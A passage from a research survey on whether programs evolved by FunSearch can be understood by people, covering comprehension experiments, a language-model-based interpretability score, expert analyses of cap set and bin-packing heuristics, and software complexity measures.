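In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied how the form of a set of rules affects its readers. They varied the size of decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, by adding lines or by adding terms to a rule's outcome. They also varied how often the same input condition appeared and the number of "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that can recur across the set. Some versions named a chunk and others spelled it out each time.

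*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report of this work, gives an example in which the first line defines the situation as "windy" if an alien is checking the news or coughing. Later rules can then use "windy" instead of repeating both conditions. This makes the later rules shorter, but the reader has to learn the name and look it up. Helper functions in a program have the same tradeoff.

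In six experiments with 150 people each, participants worked out the result of a set of rules, checked a suggested result, or said what would follow if an input were different. According to Slack and colleagues' summary, more complex rules made people slower but had no significant effect on accuracy.

If the test had recorded only right answers, the simple and complex rules would have seemed equally understandable. Without a tight time limit, readers can compensate for complexity by working more slowly, up to a point. A test of whether an engineer understands a program should therefore also record how long the answers take, especially if the engineer will have to deal with the program during a failure.

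### Short code, different tasks and student readers

Far more experiments have used code written by people. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) examined 95 of them, published between 1979 and 2019. The median number of participants was 34. In 54% of the studies all the participants were students, and in under 10% all were professional programmers.

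The pieces of code in these studies were mostly short. One team used 3 to 24 lines, another aimed for 30 to 70, and a third considered 50 to 100 ideal. Researchers have good reason to keep the code short, because it has to fit into a session of reasonable length and because a longer program differs from its alternatives in more ways, which makes it hard to say what caused a difference in understanding. As a result, most of this research concerns code about as long as a FunSearch function, and much less of it applies to a file of several hundred lines.

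Line count is also an unreliable way to match two pieces of code for difficulty. Feitelson compares two that researchers have used. One has 22 lines and does little more than increase a vehicle's speed up to a maximum. The other has 11 lines and counts the 1s in a block of binary data by looking up each half-byte in a table. The shorter one is much harder, especially for a reader who doesn't know bitwise operations.

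Studies of program comprehension differ as much in the tasks they give readers as in the code they use. In Wyrich and colleagues' collection, 33 studies asked questions about the code, 26 asked for its output and 22 asked for a summary. Only 11 asked readers to debug the code, and 8 gave them tasks such as extending or restructuring it, so the most common tasks are weak evidence of whether readers could adapt a program. Over a third of the studies relied on a single kind of measurement.

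Different measures of comprehension often disagree. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) found seven studies that compared such measures. Five concluded that the measures were not correlated. For example, the people who answered fastest were not necessarily the most accurate.

The same researchers looked for evidence that a program's length affects how well people understand it. Six studies supported an effect and seven did not. All six supporting studies included students, while every study that tested only experts was among the other seven. Experts may thus cope equally well with shorter and longer code within the range that researchers usually test. These studies are not good evidence about programs of thousands of lines, because all 13 came from Wyrich and colleagues' collection, where long programs are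 rare.

A few experiments have used software of realistic size. In one by Wilson and colleagues, which Feitelson mentions, graduate students added features to programs of 78,000 and 100,000 lines and had to find the right place for each change themselves. Such work takes much longer than the usual hour, and another group has argued that realistic experiments require hiring professionals for days or months.

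### Using language models as readers

The cost of human participants has led to attempts to do without them. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a score called LINT, which works as follows:

1. One language model reads a program and explains it in plain language. Its instructions rule out programming jargon and a line-by-line account.
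2. A second model checks the explanation for jargon, and the first tries again if there is any.
3. A third model receives the explanation, but not the program, and writes five programs from it.
4. A computer compares the behaviour of these with the original and keeps the best result.

The LINT score for a set of programs is the average of *B*(*π*, *π*′) over the set, where *B* measures how similarly the original program *π* and its reconstruction *π*′ behave. The idea is that a program is interpretable if its behaviour can be reproduced from a description in ordinary words.

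All the models were copies of GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues first used ten well-known problems, such as sorting a list, and gave each one a clear C program and a deliberately unreadable one. All the clear programs scored 1.0 and all the unreadable ones scored 0.

The next experiment used policies, programs that decide what to do at each step, for a strategy game called MicroRTS. Twenty came from an automated search and ten from human programmers. Useless code was inserted to make the policies less interpretable without changing their behaviour. The table gives the share of game situations in which the reconstructed policy chose the same actions as the original.

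| Policies | Unchanged | With some useless lines | With more useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized (10 or 23 lines added) | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Human-written (38 or 71 lines added) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With 23 useless lines added, the reconstructions of the synthesized policies were no closer to the originals than a different policy picked at random from the same set, which scored 0.733. The added lines resemble bloat, so this is some evidence that bloat makes a program harder to explain. The synthesized policy that Bashir and colleagues print as representative has ten lines, so 23 more would make it over three times as long. The scores of the human-written policies fell less, even though more lines were added to them, possibly because they were in Java, which was far more common in GPT-4's training data than the special language of the synthesized policies.

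No person read any of these programs, and Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the standard. They point out that a language model may know much more about strategy games than a beginner does, or much less about an unusual programming language than its users. The same programs would probably also score higher with a stronger model, though people would find them no easier to understand. An explanation that works for a model also may not work for a person. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy.

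LINT also tests only whether an explanation preserves what a program does. The representative policy gives training new workers priority over everything else by putting that instruction in its own loop inside the main loop. GPT-4's explanation and the reconstructed program both omit this priority. The two programs still behave alike, because at the start of a game the player can't yet afford or carry out the competing actions. If a game started with more resources and buildings, they might well behave differently. A reader who relied on the explanation would not know why the original works or when the reconstruction would fail, despite the high score.

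### Testing readers of an evolved program

None of the experiments described above measured how well people understood evolved programs of different lengths. Bashir and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically assessed the interpretability of synthesized policies, probably because participants would need to know both programming and the program's subject.

To test how length affects understanding, an experimenter could use the programs saved during a search, giving different groups an early, a middle and a late version for the same task. These versions differ in length, but the late one will usually score better and may also be denser. The experimenter would therefore also need versions lengthened in other ways, for example by leaving in code that has no effect on the score.

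The evaluator can check a reader's predictions about the program, both for a single engineer and in an experiment. The reader first predicts which of several parts can be removed without lowering the score, or which of two constants matters more. The examiner then makes the changes and runs the evaluator. To test whether the reader knows when the program would stop working, the examiner can ask for a kind of input that the program will handle badly, then run the program on it.

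The evaluator can confirm that a prediction was right but not that the reader had a good reason for it. The reader should therefore write down the reason before the program runs, and someone has to grade it. Feitelson recommends preparing a marking key for such answers, using several judges, and deciding in advance how to settle their disagreements.

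## Reading programs of ten to thirty lines: FunSearch

Without such experiments, the evidence about FunSearch's programs comes from experts who read several of them closely and published their findings. The people who built FunSearch read its programs for two related mathematical problems. Two scheduling researchers from outside the project read its programs for bin packing to find out whether they were really interpretable.

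### A cap set in eight dimensions

A point in the cap set problem is a list of *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points. The largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496 of them. FunSearch found one with 512, but only in 4 of 140 runs. The 33-line priority function used to build it first counts the zeros in a point. If there are none, it adds *n*², or 64, to the point's score. It then compares entry 1 with entry 7, entry 2 with entry 6, and entry 3 with entry 5 (Python numbers the entries from 0), and multiplies the score by 1.5 for each pair that matches. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call such a match a reflection.

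They started with the 512 points rather than the code, looking at them in the order in which the skeleton had added them. They were surprised to find that the first 128 contained no zeros. These were exactly half of the 256 points without zeros, and the team wanted to know which half. They got the idea of counting reflections from the comparisons in the code, and found that, of the points without zeros, the set contains exactly those with at least two reflections. A patient reader can confirm this by working out the function by hand. It gives each of these 128 points a value of at least 255 and every other point a value below 220, so the skeleton considers these 128 first.

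The other 384 points, 256 with four non-zero entries and 128 with five, took more work to describe. Counting reflections also helps here, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues had to find the remaining conditions by studying the points themselves. They ended up with a program that builds the set directly from four groups of 128 points. It is about as long as the priority function but replaces the skeleton as well. A reader can see from it what the set contains.

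This is still only part of an explanation. The new program lists 24 combinations of positions that may hold the four non-zero entries, but gives no rule for choosing these 24 over the others. One clue is that the Hill cap, a set of 112 points that is the largest possible in six dimensions, has a similar structure. It also combines half of the points without zeros, selected by their reflections, with points in which half the entries are zero. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it is worth studying whether such constructions extend to higher dimensions.

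### A symmetry in twelve lines

The same team learned more from a program for admissible sets. The vectors in an admissible set have *n* entries, of which exactly *w* are non-zero. No two vectors may have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and either a 1 or a 2.

A large admissible set proves a lower bound on the cap set capacity, which measures how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions. If *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity is the least upper bound of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*). For example, the largest cap set in four dimensions has 20 points, so the capacity is at least 20^(1/4), or about 2.11. Before FunSearch, the best lower bound was 2.2180. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 with the following function, which yields a full-size admissible set for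 *n* = 12 and *w* = 7. Some variables have different names here than in the original, with `v` for the vector and `p` for a position in it:

```python
def priority(v, n, w):
    total = 0.0
    for p in range(n):
        if v[p] == 1:
            total -= 0.9 ** (p % 4)
        if v[p] == 2:
            total -= 0.98 ** (30 - p % 4)
        if v[p] == 1 and v[p - 4] == 1:
            total -= 0.98 ** (30 - p % 4)
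        if v[p] == 2 and v[p - 4] != 0:
            total -= 0.98 ** (30 - p % 4)
    return total
```

The expression `p % 4` is the remainder after dividing *p* by 4, which is the same for positions 0, 4 and 8. The expression `v[p - 4]` is the entry four places back, wrapping round to the end of the vector if necessary, so at position 0 it is the entry at position 8. The function therefore combines position 0 only with positions 4 and 8. The twelve positions fall into four separate triples: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}.

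The score stays the same if the three entries of a triple rotate. For example, if positions 0, 4 and 8 hold 1, 2 and 0, they contribute −2.09 to the score. Rotating the entries to 0, 1 and 2 leaves that contribution unchanged, but swapping the 1 and the 2 instead changes it to −1.55.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed this pattern in the 23-line version, which they had evolved to be easier to interpret, although the twelve-line original has it too. They also checked the finished set and found that it was symmetric too. A symmetric score does not guarantee this, because the skeleton might accept a vector and reject its rotated copy.

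They then rewrote the skeleton so that the search could produce only symmetric sets. Each triple now had 7 possible forms instead of 27, because the skeleton adds the rotated copies itself and some forms can never occur in a symmetric admissible set. For *n* = 24, this leaves 7⁸ combinations (about 5.8 million) in place of 3²⁴ (about 282 billion), before the condition on *w* reduces both numbers further. In the smaller space, FunSearch could handle larger values of *n*:

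| Admissible set | Vectors | Lower bound on the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = 12, *w* = 7, unrestricted search | 792 | 2.2184 |
| *n* = 15, *w* = 10, symmetric | 3,003 | 2.2194 |
| *n* = 21, *w* = 15, symmetric | 43,596 | 2.2200 |
| *n* = 24, *w* = 17, symmetric | 237,984 | 2.2202 |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, though the new bound is still far from the best upper bound, 2.756.

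Here reading an evolved program clearly led to new mathematics. The readers understood which positions the program as a whole treats alike, and they did not need to explain the numbers 0.9, 0.98 and 30. They were also likely to find some pattern. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets for *n* = 12 and *w* = 7 are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. Short programs probably tend to produce such sets because a loop that treats many positions alike takes little code.

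The later programs were less instructive. Romera-Paredes and colleagues print the 18-line function behind the 2.2202 bound without explaining why it works. The function behind the 2.2200 bound sets a variable called `coeff` to 0 and never changes it, so a line that adds a term multiplied by `coeff` squared always adds 0. That line remained even though the team had removed unused lines before printing.

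### c12, a ladder of conditions

Bin packing is the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and a heuristic assigns each to a bin without knowing what comes next. FirstFit uses the first bin with enough room, BestFit uses the fullest such bin, and WorstFit uses the emptiest. FunSearch started from BestFit and evolved a function that scores every bin with enough room. The skeleton then uses the bin with the highest score, or the first of these in a tie.

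In one set of experiments, the bins had a capacity of 150 and the items had whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely. On lists of 1,000 items, the best evolved heuristic used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while BestFit used 4.94% more. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, call this heuristic c12. Without its description and type labels, and with the single name `gap` for a subtraction that the original repeats on every rung, it looks like this:

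```python
def heuristic(item, bins):
    def score(gap):
        if gap <= 2:
            return 4
        elif gap <= 3:
            return 3
        elif gap <= 5:
            return 2
        elif gap <= 7:
            return 1
        elif gap <= 9:
            return 0.9
        elif gap <= 12:
            return 0.95
        elif gap <= 15:
            return 0.97
        elif gap <= 18:
            return 0.98
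        elif gap <= 20:
            return 0.98
        elif gap <= 21:
            return 0.98
        else:
            return 0.99
    return np.array([score(space - item) for space in bins])
```

The score depends only on the gap, the space the item would leave in the bin. Gaps of 7 or less score from 1 to 4, with the highest scores for the tightest fits. Gaps from 8 to 21 score from 0.9 to 0.98, and larger gaps score 0.99.

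The differences between the scores for middling gaps have no effect, though they look like a finely graded preference. An empty bin is always available, and it scores 0.99 because even the largest item leaves 50 units free. A bin with a middling gap is therefore never chosen, whether it scores 0.9 or 0.98. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines, from `elif gap <= 9` to the second `return 0.98`, could be deleted without any change in behaviour. The computer executes these lines, so a reader can recognise them as useless only by considering the skeleton and the supply of empty bins as well as the function.

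This leaves a simple rule. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, c12 uses one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be a new one. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and the open bins have 65 and 90 units left. BestFit would choose the bin with 65, leaving a gap of 15, which is too small for any later item because the smallest has size 20. The c12 rule chooses the bin with 90, leaving 40 units that can still hold another item.

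Herrmann and Pallez tested this interpretation by writing the simple rule as a separate program and running both programs on 1,000 lists of 500 items. The two used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the lists and differed by one bin on the rest. Both used about 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit on average. The explanation also implies that the rule should do worse on short lists, because leaving space open helps only if enough items arrive to fill it. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did do worse than BestFit on average. A reader who understands the explanation can therefore say why the rule works and when it would stop working.

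### c14, five lines of algebra

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also evolved a heuristic for bins of capacity 100 and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which in this case is a hump-shaped curve with an average of about 40. The best result, which Herrmann and Pallez call c14, did extremely well. On a list of 100,000 items, it came within 0.03% of the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for BestFit. It has five lines, which look like this with more descriptive names for the inputs:

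```python
def heuristic(size, space):
    score = (space - max(space))**2 / size + space**2 / size**2 + space**2 / size**3
    score[space > size] *= -1
    score[1:] -= score[:-1]
    return score
```

Here `space` lists the space left in every bin that can hold the item, and each line works on the whole list at once. Since there is always an empty bin, `max(space)` equals the capacity. Write *s* for the size of the item, *c* for the capacity and *b* for the space left in a bin. The second line then computes

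*f*(*b*) = (*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³.

This is large for a nearly full bin and falls as the space increases until *b* reaches *c*/(1 + 1/*s* + 1/*s*²), then rises slightly. For an item of size 20, the turning point is 95. The third line makes the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. If the function stopped here, a reader could easily describe it as using a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise opening a new bin in nearly all cases.

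The fourth line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, using the scores from before this line ran. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives and the bins have 30, 70 and 100 units left, so the last one is empty. The second line gives the first bin a score of 70²/20 + 30²/20² + 30²/20³ = 245 + 2.25 + 0.11 = 247.36, and the third line changes this to −247.36. The table shows the results for all three bins, first in this order and then with the two open bins swapped.

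| Space left | Score after the third line | Final score, order 30, 70, 100 | Final score, order 70, 30, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −247.36 | −247.36 | −189.50 |
| 70 | −57.86 | **189.50** | −57.86 |
| 100 (empty) | −26.25 | 31.61 | **221.11** |

In the original order, the item goes into the bin with 70 units left. After the exchange, the same item goes into a new bin, although the contents of the bins have not changed. A bin scores well if it is fairly empty and the bin before it is nearly full, because subtracting the previous bin's large negative score adds a large bonus. Which bins are neighbours also depends on the item, because the skeleton leaves out bins without enough room. For an item of size 31, the bin with 30 units left would drop out of the list, and the bin after it would get a different predecessor.

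Herrmann and Pallez say that their interpretation of c14 from the code alone ended at this fourth line. They then studied the program by experiment, running it on 50,000 items and comparing each decision with the one WorstFit would have made. When both heuristics put an item into a partly filled bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an old one. Herrmann and Pallez measured the gap WorstFit would have left in each of these cases and found that c14 tended to open a new bin if the gap would have been smaller than about 20.

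In their summary, c14 uses a perfect fit if one exists. If not, it uses the emptiest open bin, as long as that leaves a gap of more than 20. Otherwise it opens a new bin.

The number 20 does not appear in the code, whose only constants are small exponents, a −1 and the indices that pick out the neighbouring bin. But the threshold makes sense. In the slides for a talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) calculate that only 8.4% of the items are smaller than 20, so a gap smaller than that would probably stay empty. The heuristic follows the same principle as c12, but its readers could not recognise this from the formula.

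Their summary of c14 is only approximate. In the example above, it predicts that c14 will choose the bin with 70 units in both orders, because that leaves a gap of 50, but in one order c14 opens a new bin. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the difference from the real behaviour is not negligible. They also say they describe only their successful experiments, so finding even this approximate rule took more work than the published account shows.

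### A replacement with two thresholds

From c12 and c14 they derived a simpler heuristic to take the place of both:

1. If some bin would have a gap of at most *a*, use the one with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would have a gap of at least *b*, and choose among them by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

This is a surrogate, a simpler program written to reproduce the behaviour of a synthesized one closely enough to explain it. It also used slightly fewer bins than the programs it explains. The table gives the average savings with the best thresholds that Herrmann and Pallez found.

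| Item sizes | Surrogate | Saving over the FunSearch heuristic | Saving over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | FirstFit version, *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | WorstFit version, *a* = 1, *b* = 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

The margins over c12 and c14 are small, and choosing the best thresholds for each distribution gives the surrogate some advantage. But several other pairs of thresholds did about as well, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. All the tuning and testing took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas a language-model search takes thousands or even millions of model calls.

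A bigger advantage is that people can adapt the surrogate to new conditions. In their slides, Herrmann and Pallez set the thresholds for uniformly distributed sizes from the smallest size, *x*. They accept gaps of up to *x*/3 and avoid larger gaps up to *x* + 1. For *x* = 20 these limits are about 7 and 21, which also gives a meaning to the same two unexplained numbers in c12. The two researchers can also say how badly the rule may fail. If too few items arrive, or only small ones, the space it keeps open stays empty, and it may use up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times as many bins as necessary. For a capacity *c* of 100 and *b* = 21, this is about 1.27 times.

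### Items of other sizes

A heuristic that does well on one distribution of sizes may do badly on others. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved heuristics, three of them from FunSearch, and five older rules on 6,064 lists of items from 12 collections. BestFit did best overall. Most of the evolved heuristics generalised poorly, although one, c12, came second. The worst of the ten, c14, used on average 113.21% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.85% for BestFit, and came first or tied for first on only one list.

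Most readers would expect the opposite from looking at the two programs. The fixed thresholds in c12 seem to suit only one range of sizes, while c14 takes the capacity from the data and looks like a general formula. The result for c12 is less surprising once a reader understands the program. In 9 of the 12 collections the bins hold 1,000 units or more, so gaps of 21 or less are probably rare, and without them c12 does the same as FirstFit. Nothing comparable in c14's formula shows a reader that it will fail.

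Sim and colleagues also generated lists of items between 20 and 100 in size, arranging each so that one particular heuristic would win. Heuristic c12 came within 10% of the winner on all 800 lists that it had not won, but c14 did so on only 6% of the 800 that it had not won.

Herrmann and Pallez conclude from their own tests that c12 isn't robust to changes in the distribution either. This is consistent with its second place, because c12 beat BestFit on the kind of items it had evolved for but did worse than BestFit on the wider collection.

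Understanding a program can also make it easier to tune. Sim and colleagues automatically adjusted the ten thresholds of c12 on five lists drawn from its original distribution. The tuned version was worse than the original on all four of the standard collections with items from that distribution, and on lists of 1,000 items its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%. Herrmann and Pallez had worked out that most of the benefit comes from two boundaries, so they could try many pairs of values for them.

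### How much came from reading

The mathematical cases support the FunSearch team's claim that its programs are easier to understand than lists of numbers. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) had similar success in *The Art of Being Difficult*. They used FunSearch to find inputs on which well-known algorithms do badly, then simplified the best programs by hand. The group is partly independent of the FunSearch team, as one of its four researchers works at Google DeepMind and the others work at universities.

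In one case the researchers wanted a list of items that makes BestFit waste as many bins as possible, on average, when the items arrive in random order. An ordinary numerical search found 13 different sizes with no visible pattern, for which BestFit used 1.478 times as many bins as necessary. FunSearch's program reached 1.497 with a list that repeated a few sizes. They simplified the list to two sizes, such as six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7, for bins of capacity 1.

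It is easy to see why this works. The six larger items fill one bin exactly and the seven smaller ones fill another, so two bins are enough. But any bin that contains both sizes wastes some space, and BestFit then needs a third bin. With larger numbers in place of 6 and 7, an order that avoids mixing the sizes becomes less likely, and the average ratio approaches 1.5. The previous best lower bound was 1.3, and the two-size list raised it to 1.5.

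Nikoleit and colleagues add that some of FunSearch's programs relied on hard-coded constants and offered little insight. The successes come from programs that experts had selected as promising, so they don't show how often reading an evolved program yields insight.

Herrmann and Pallez set a stricter standard, asking whether anyone could have predicted from the code that a heuristic would beat BestFit. They answer no for c14 and for a heuristic from a later system called EoH, but found the performance of c12 relatively easy to interpret. Such predictions are hard for any heuristic, because the total number of bins depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions. Someone who knows exactly how FirstFit and BestFit work may still not know which will do better on a given distribution. But c14 also fails an easier test. A reader who knows how much space is left in every bin still can't say where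 the next item will go without knowing the order of the bins.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the critics' main idea in words. They wrote that several of their heuristics use a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and that BestFit may leave gaps of 18 or 19 that no item can fill. Herrmann and Pallez started from these heuristics, and they concede that knowing something could beat BestFit may have helped them. They then reduced the idea to two adjustable numbers and stated the conditions under which it works.

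Their slides from July 2025 conclude that the evolved heuristics are interpretable, with "not that easily ?" in brackets, while their later paper calls the heuristics largely opaque even to experts. Both rest on much the same analysis, so the disagreement is partly about how much experimenting can still count as interpreting a program.

Length was a poor guide to difficulty. Readers had far more trouble with c14, which has 5 lines, than with c12, which has 25. In c12, the score of a bin depends on a single number, the gap, so a reader can consider one branch at a time and then combine the results. In c14, the score depends on the item, the bin and the bin before it, and the choice of bin depends on all the scores together. The twelve-line function for admissible sets also relates entries to their neighbours, but each position affects only two others, always the same two, and its readers noticed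 this regularity.

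## What size and complexity measures predict about comprehension

If a five-line program can be harder to understand than a 25-line one, someone planning to read a program needs to know more than its length. Software engineers have several other measures that a tool can compute in seconds, before anyone reads the code. Most of the common ones rank c12 and c14 in the same order as line count does, which is the wrong order. In experiments on human-written code, such measures barely predicted how well people understood a function, though some roughly predicted how long it took them.

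### The measures and how to compute them

The simplest measure is the number of lines of code, usually excluding blank lines and comments. This count depends on layout. The listing of c14 above has five lines, but the version that Sim and colleagues print has seven statements, counting the header, because it builds the long formula in three steps.

*Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it is one more than the number of decisions, such as `if`, `elif` and loops. Three `if` statements in a row allow eight routes through the code, but their cyclomatic complexity is 4, because four of those routes can be combined to produce the other four.

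The company SonarSource introduced *cognitive complexity* in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes its rules. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop or a conditional, adds a point, and nesting adds more. A loop adds 1 point, a conditional inside it adds 2, and another structure inside that adds 3. Ten conditions nested inside one another would therefore add 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points, while a switch statement with ten cases adds 1.

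Maurice Halstead's measures, also from the 1970s, count symbols. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `+` or `<=`, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. Write *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number of different operators and operands, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ for the number of times they occur in total. Then

volume *V* = (*N*₁ + *N*₂) · log₂(*n*₁ + *n*₂),

difficulty *D* = (*n*₁ / 2) · (*N*₂ / *n*₂),

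effort *E* = *D* · *V*.

Volume is the number of bits needed to write the program if every symbol takes the same number of bits. Difficulty rises with the number of distinct operators and the average number of times each operand appears.

Programmers disagree about what counts as an operator. In the table below, operators are arithmetic, comparison and assignment symbols, and operands are all names and numbers outside the function headers, except the names of called functions. The counts come from the listings in the previous section.

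| Measure | c12 | c14 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 25 | 5 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 11 | 1 |
| Cognitive complexity | 11 | 0 |
| Different operators, different operands | 2, 21 | 8, 6 |
| Total operators, total operands | 11, 35 | 17, 22 |
| Halstead volume | 208 | 148 |
| Halstead difficulty | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| Halstead effort | 347 | 2,178 |

Lines, paths, cognitive complexity and volume all rate c12 as harder than c14, yet c12 is the one that Herrmann and Pallez could interpret from the code. They found the ten-line heuristic from EoH less opaque than c14, because the score of a bin depends only on that bin and the item, but still largely hard to explain. From easiest to hardest to understand, the three programs have 25, 10 and 5 lines, which is the reverse of the order line count would predict, though three programs and two readers are not much evidence.

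The measures fail partly because they depend on notation. The line `score[space > size] *= -1` in c14 tests every bin and changes only some of them, but it contains no `if`, so it adds nothing to the path count. Written with ordinary loops and conditions instead of list operations, c14 would have a cyclomatic complexity of about 4. If the eleven scores of c12 were stored in a table and searched with a loop that contains one condition, its cyclomatic and cognitive complexity would both fall from 11 to 3, but a reader would still have to make sense of the same eleven scores. Deleting the ten lines of c12 that have no effect would lower its cyclomatic complexity from 11 to 6.

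Halstead's effort is six times higher for c14 than for c12, because c14 uses eight operators on six operands repeatedly. But this difference depends on the counting rule. If we also count keywords, brackets and function calls as operators, and take both programs as Sim and colleagues print them, with c12 repeating its subtraction in every condition, each program has an effort of about 6,000. Halstead's effort is a poor basis for deciding which program is harder, since the sixfold difference can disappear without any change in what the programs do.

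### 121 measures against 63 readers

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough test of such measures in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. They computed 121 measures for each of 50 Java methods, which were roughly 30 to 70 lines long and came from ten well-known systems. Most of the measures described the code, such as lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, but a few described the documentation or the reader's experience. The 63 participants were mostly students, but 13 were professional developers. Each was given up to eight methods and could look up anything the code used, including on the web. Participants who said they had understood a method then answered three questions about it without being able to see it. The study collected 444 evaluations.

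Scalabrino and colleagues recorded whether people thought they had understood, how long they took and how many answers were right. They also combined the last two into a single score,

*A* · (1 − *t* / *t*max),

where *A* is the share of correct answers, *t* is the time taken and *t*max is the longest time anyone took on that method. A person who got two of the three answers right in half the maximum time scores 0.33.

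Scalabrino and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which compares the evaluations in pairs and runs from 1, when two measures put every pair in the same order, to −1, when they put every pair in opposite orders. The strongest correlation between any measure and any of these results was 0.16 in size. Leaving ties aside, the measure and the result put 58% of the pairs in the same order and 42% in opposite orders, or the reverse. Of the 73 measures left after near-duplicates were removed, 51 had correlations below 0.1 in size with every result, which by convention counts as no correlation. Only one measure reached that threshold for time, at 0.11.

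This is strong evidence that the measures don't predict differences in comprehension between methods of similar size. It is weaker evidence about length, because the longest methods were little more than twice as long as the shortest. Length would very probably predict some difference in comprehension between methods of 10 lines and methods of 1,000.

Correct answers also varied at least as much between readers as between methods. The variance was 0.13 between people who read the same method and 0.12 between methods that the same person read. No measure computed from the code alone can account for differences between readers. In about a fifth of the evaluations, a person claimed to understand the method and then got at most one of the three answers right.

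Combining measures helps somewhat. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, smaller version of the data, with 324 evaluations by 46 developers. According to Scalabrino and colleagues, they showed that a statistical model using many measures could partly separate understandable cases from the others. On the larger data set, Scalabrino and colleagues' best model reached a correlation of 0.37 with the share of correct answers, but it was typically wrong by about one answer in three. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average time was 143 seconds. They concluded that such models are not yet good enough to use in practice.

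### Why most measures repeat the line count

Adding more measures does not help much, partly because they overlap. Scalabrino and colleagues discarded 48 of their 121 measures because each correlated strongly with another (a *τ* of at least 0.7). Many measures are counts, and a count tends to grow with the code. If code has one decision every five lines, a function of 100 lines has a cyclomatic complexity of about 21 and one of 200 lines has about 41. A researcher who finds that people make more mistakes with high-complexity functions may therefore only be seeing that people make more mistakes with long ones.

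To find out whether the number of paths matters independently of length, researchers have to compare functions of the same length, or include length in the statistical model and see what the path count adds. Similarly, when an evolved program is reported to have "high complexity", the figure may reflect only its number of lines. Dividing the figure by the number of lines gives a density and removes much of the effect of length.

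### Reading time and correct answers

Cognitive complexity has better support than most measures, but mainly as a predictor of how long people take to understand code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues found ten earlier experiments with available data, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. Across these, people took longer over code with higher cognitive complexity, and the measure was also related to their ratings of how understandable the code was. Results were mixed for the correctness of people's answers and for physical signs such as brain activity.

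Muñoz Barón and colleagues emphasize that the ten studies used different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. Still, the difference between time and correctness matters to someone who has to rely on a program. If a high score means that readers need twenty minutes instead of ten, they can be given twenty minutes. SonarSource's own evidence was weaker. The company checked whether 22 open-source projects fixed the code its tool had flagged, and reported that developers accepted the measure in 77% of cases. But developers may fix code because a tool flagged it, whether or not they found it hard to understand.

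One of the studies that Muñoz Barón and colleagues review suggests that simple complexity measures predict only the easier of the four levels of understanding. Kasto and Whalley compared measures of code with students' answers in a first-year Java exam. Cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting were significantly related to how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but there was no significant relation for questions that asked them to explain in plain English what the code did. The programs had only one or two methods, and plain-English answers are harder to mark consistently, so the study may have missed a relation.

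Peitek and colleagues measured concentration by scanning people's brains while they read code. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, people concentrated more on code with higher values for Halstead's measures and for DepDegree, which counts how often one operation uses a value that another has set. They concentrated less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity, and lines of code had the weakest correlation with concentration. The sample was small, the researchers had not chosen the code to answer this question, and they warned that the correlations might not be statistically significant.

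If the pattern is real, it fits the two bin-packing programs. None of the ten conditions in c12 uses a value that another has computed. Lines 3 and 4 of c14 both rework the scores from line 2, so a reader who misunderstands line 2 can't correct the mistake by reading line 4 carefully.

### Density, surprise and repetition

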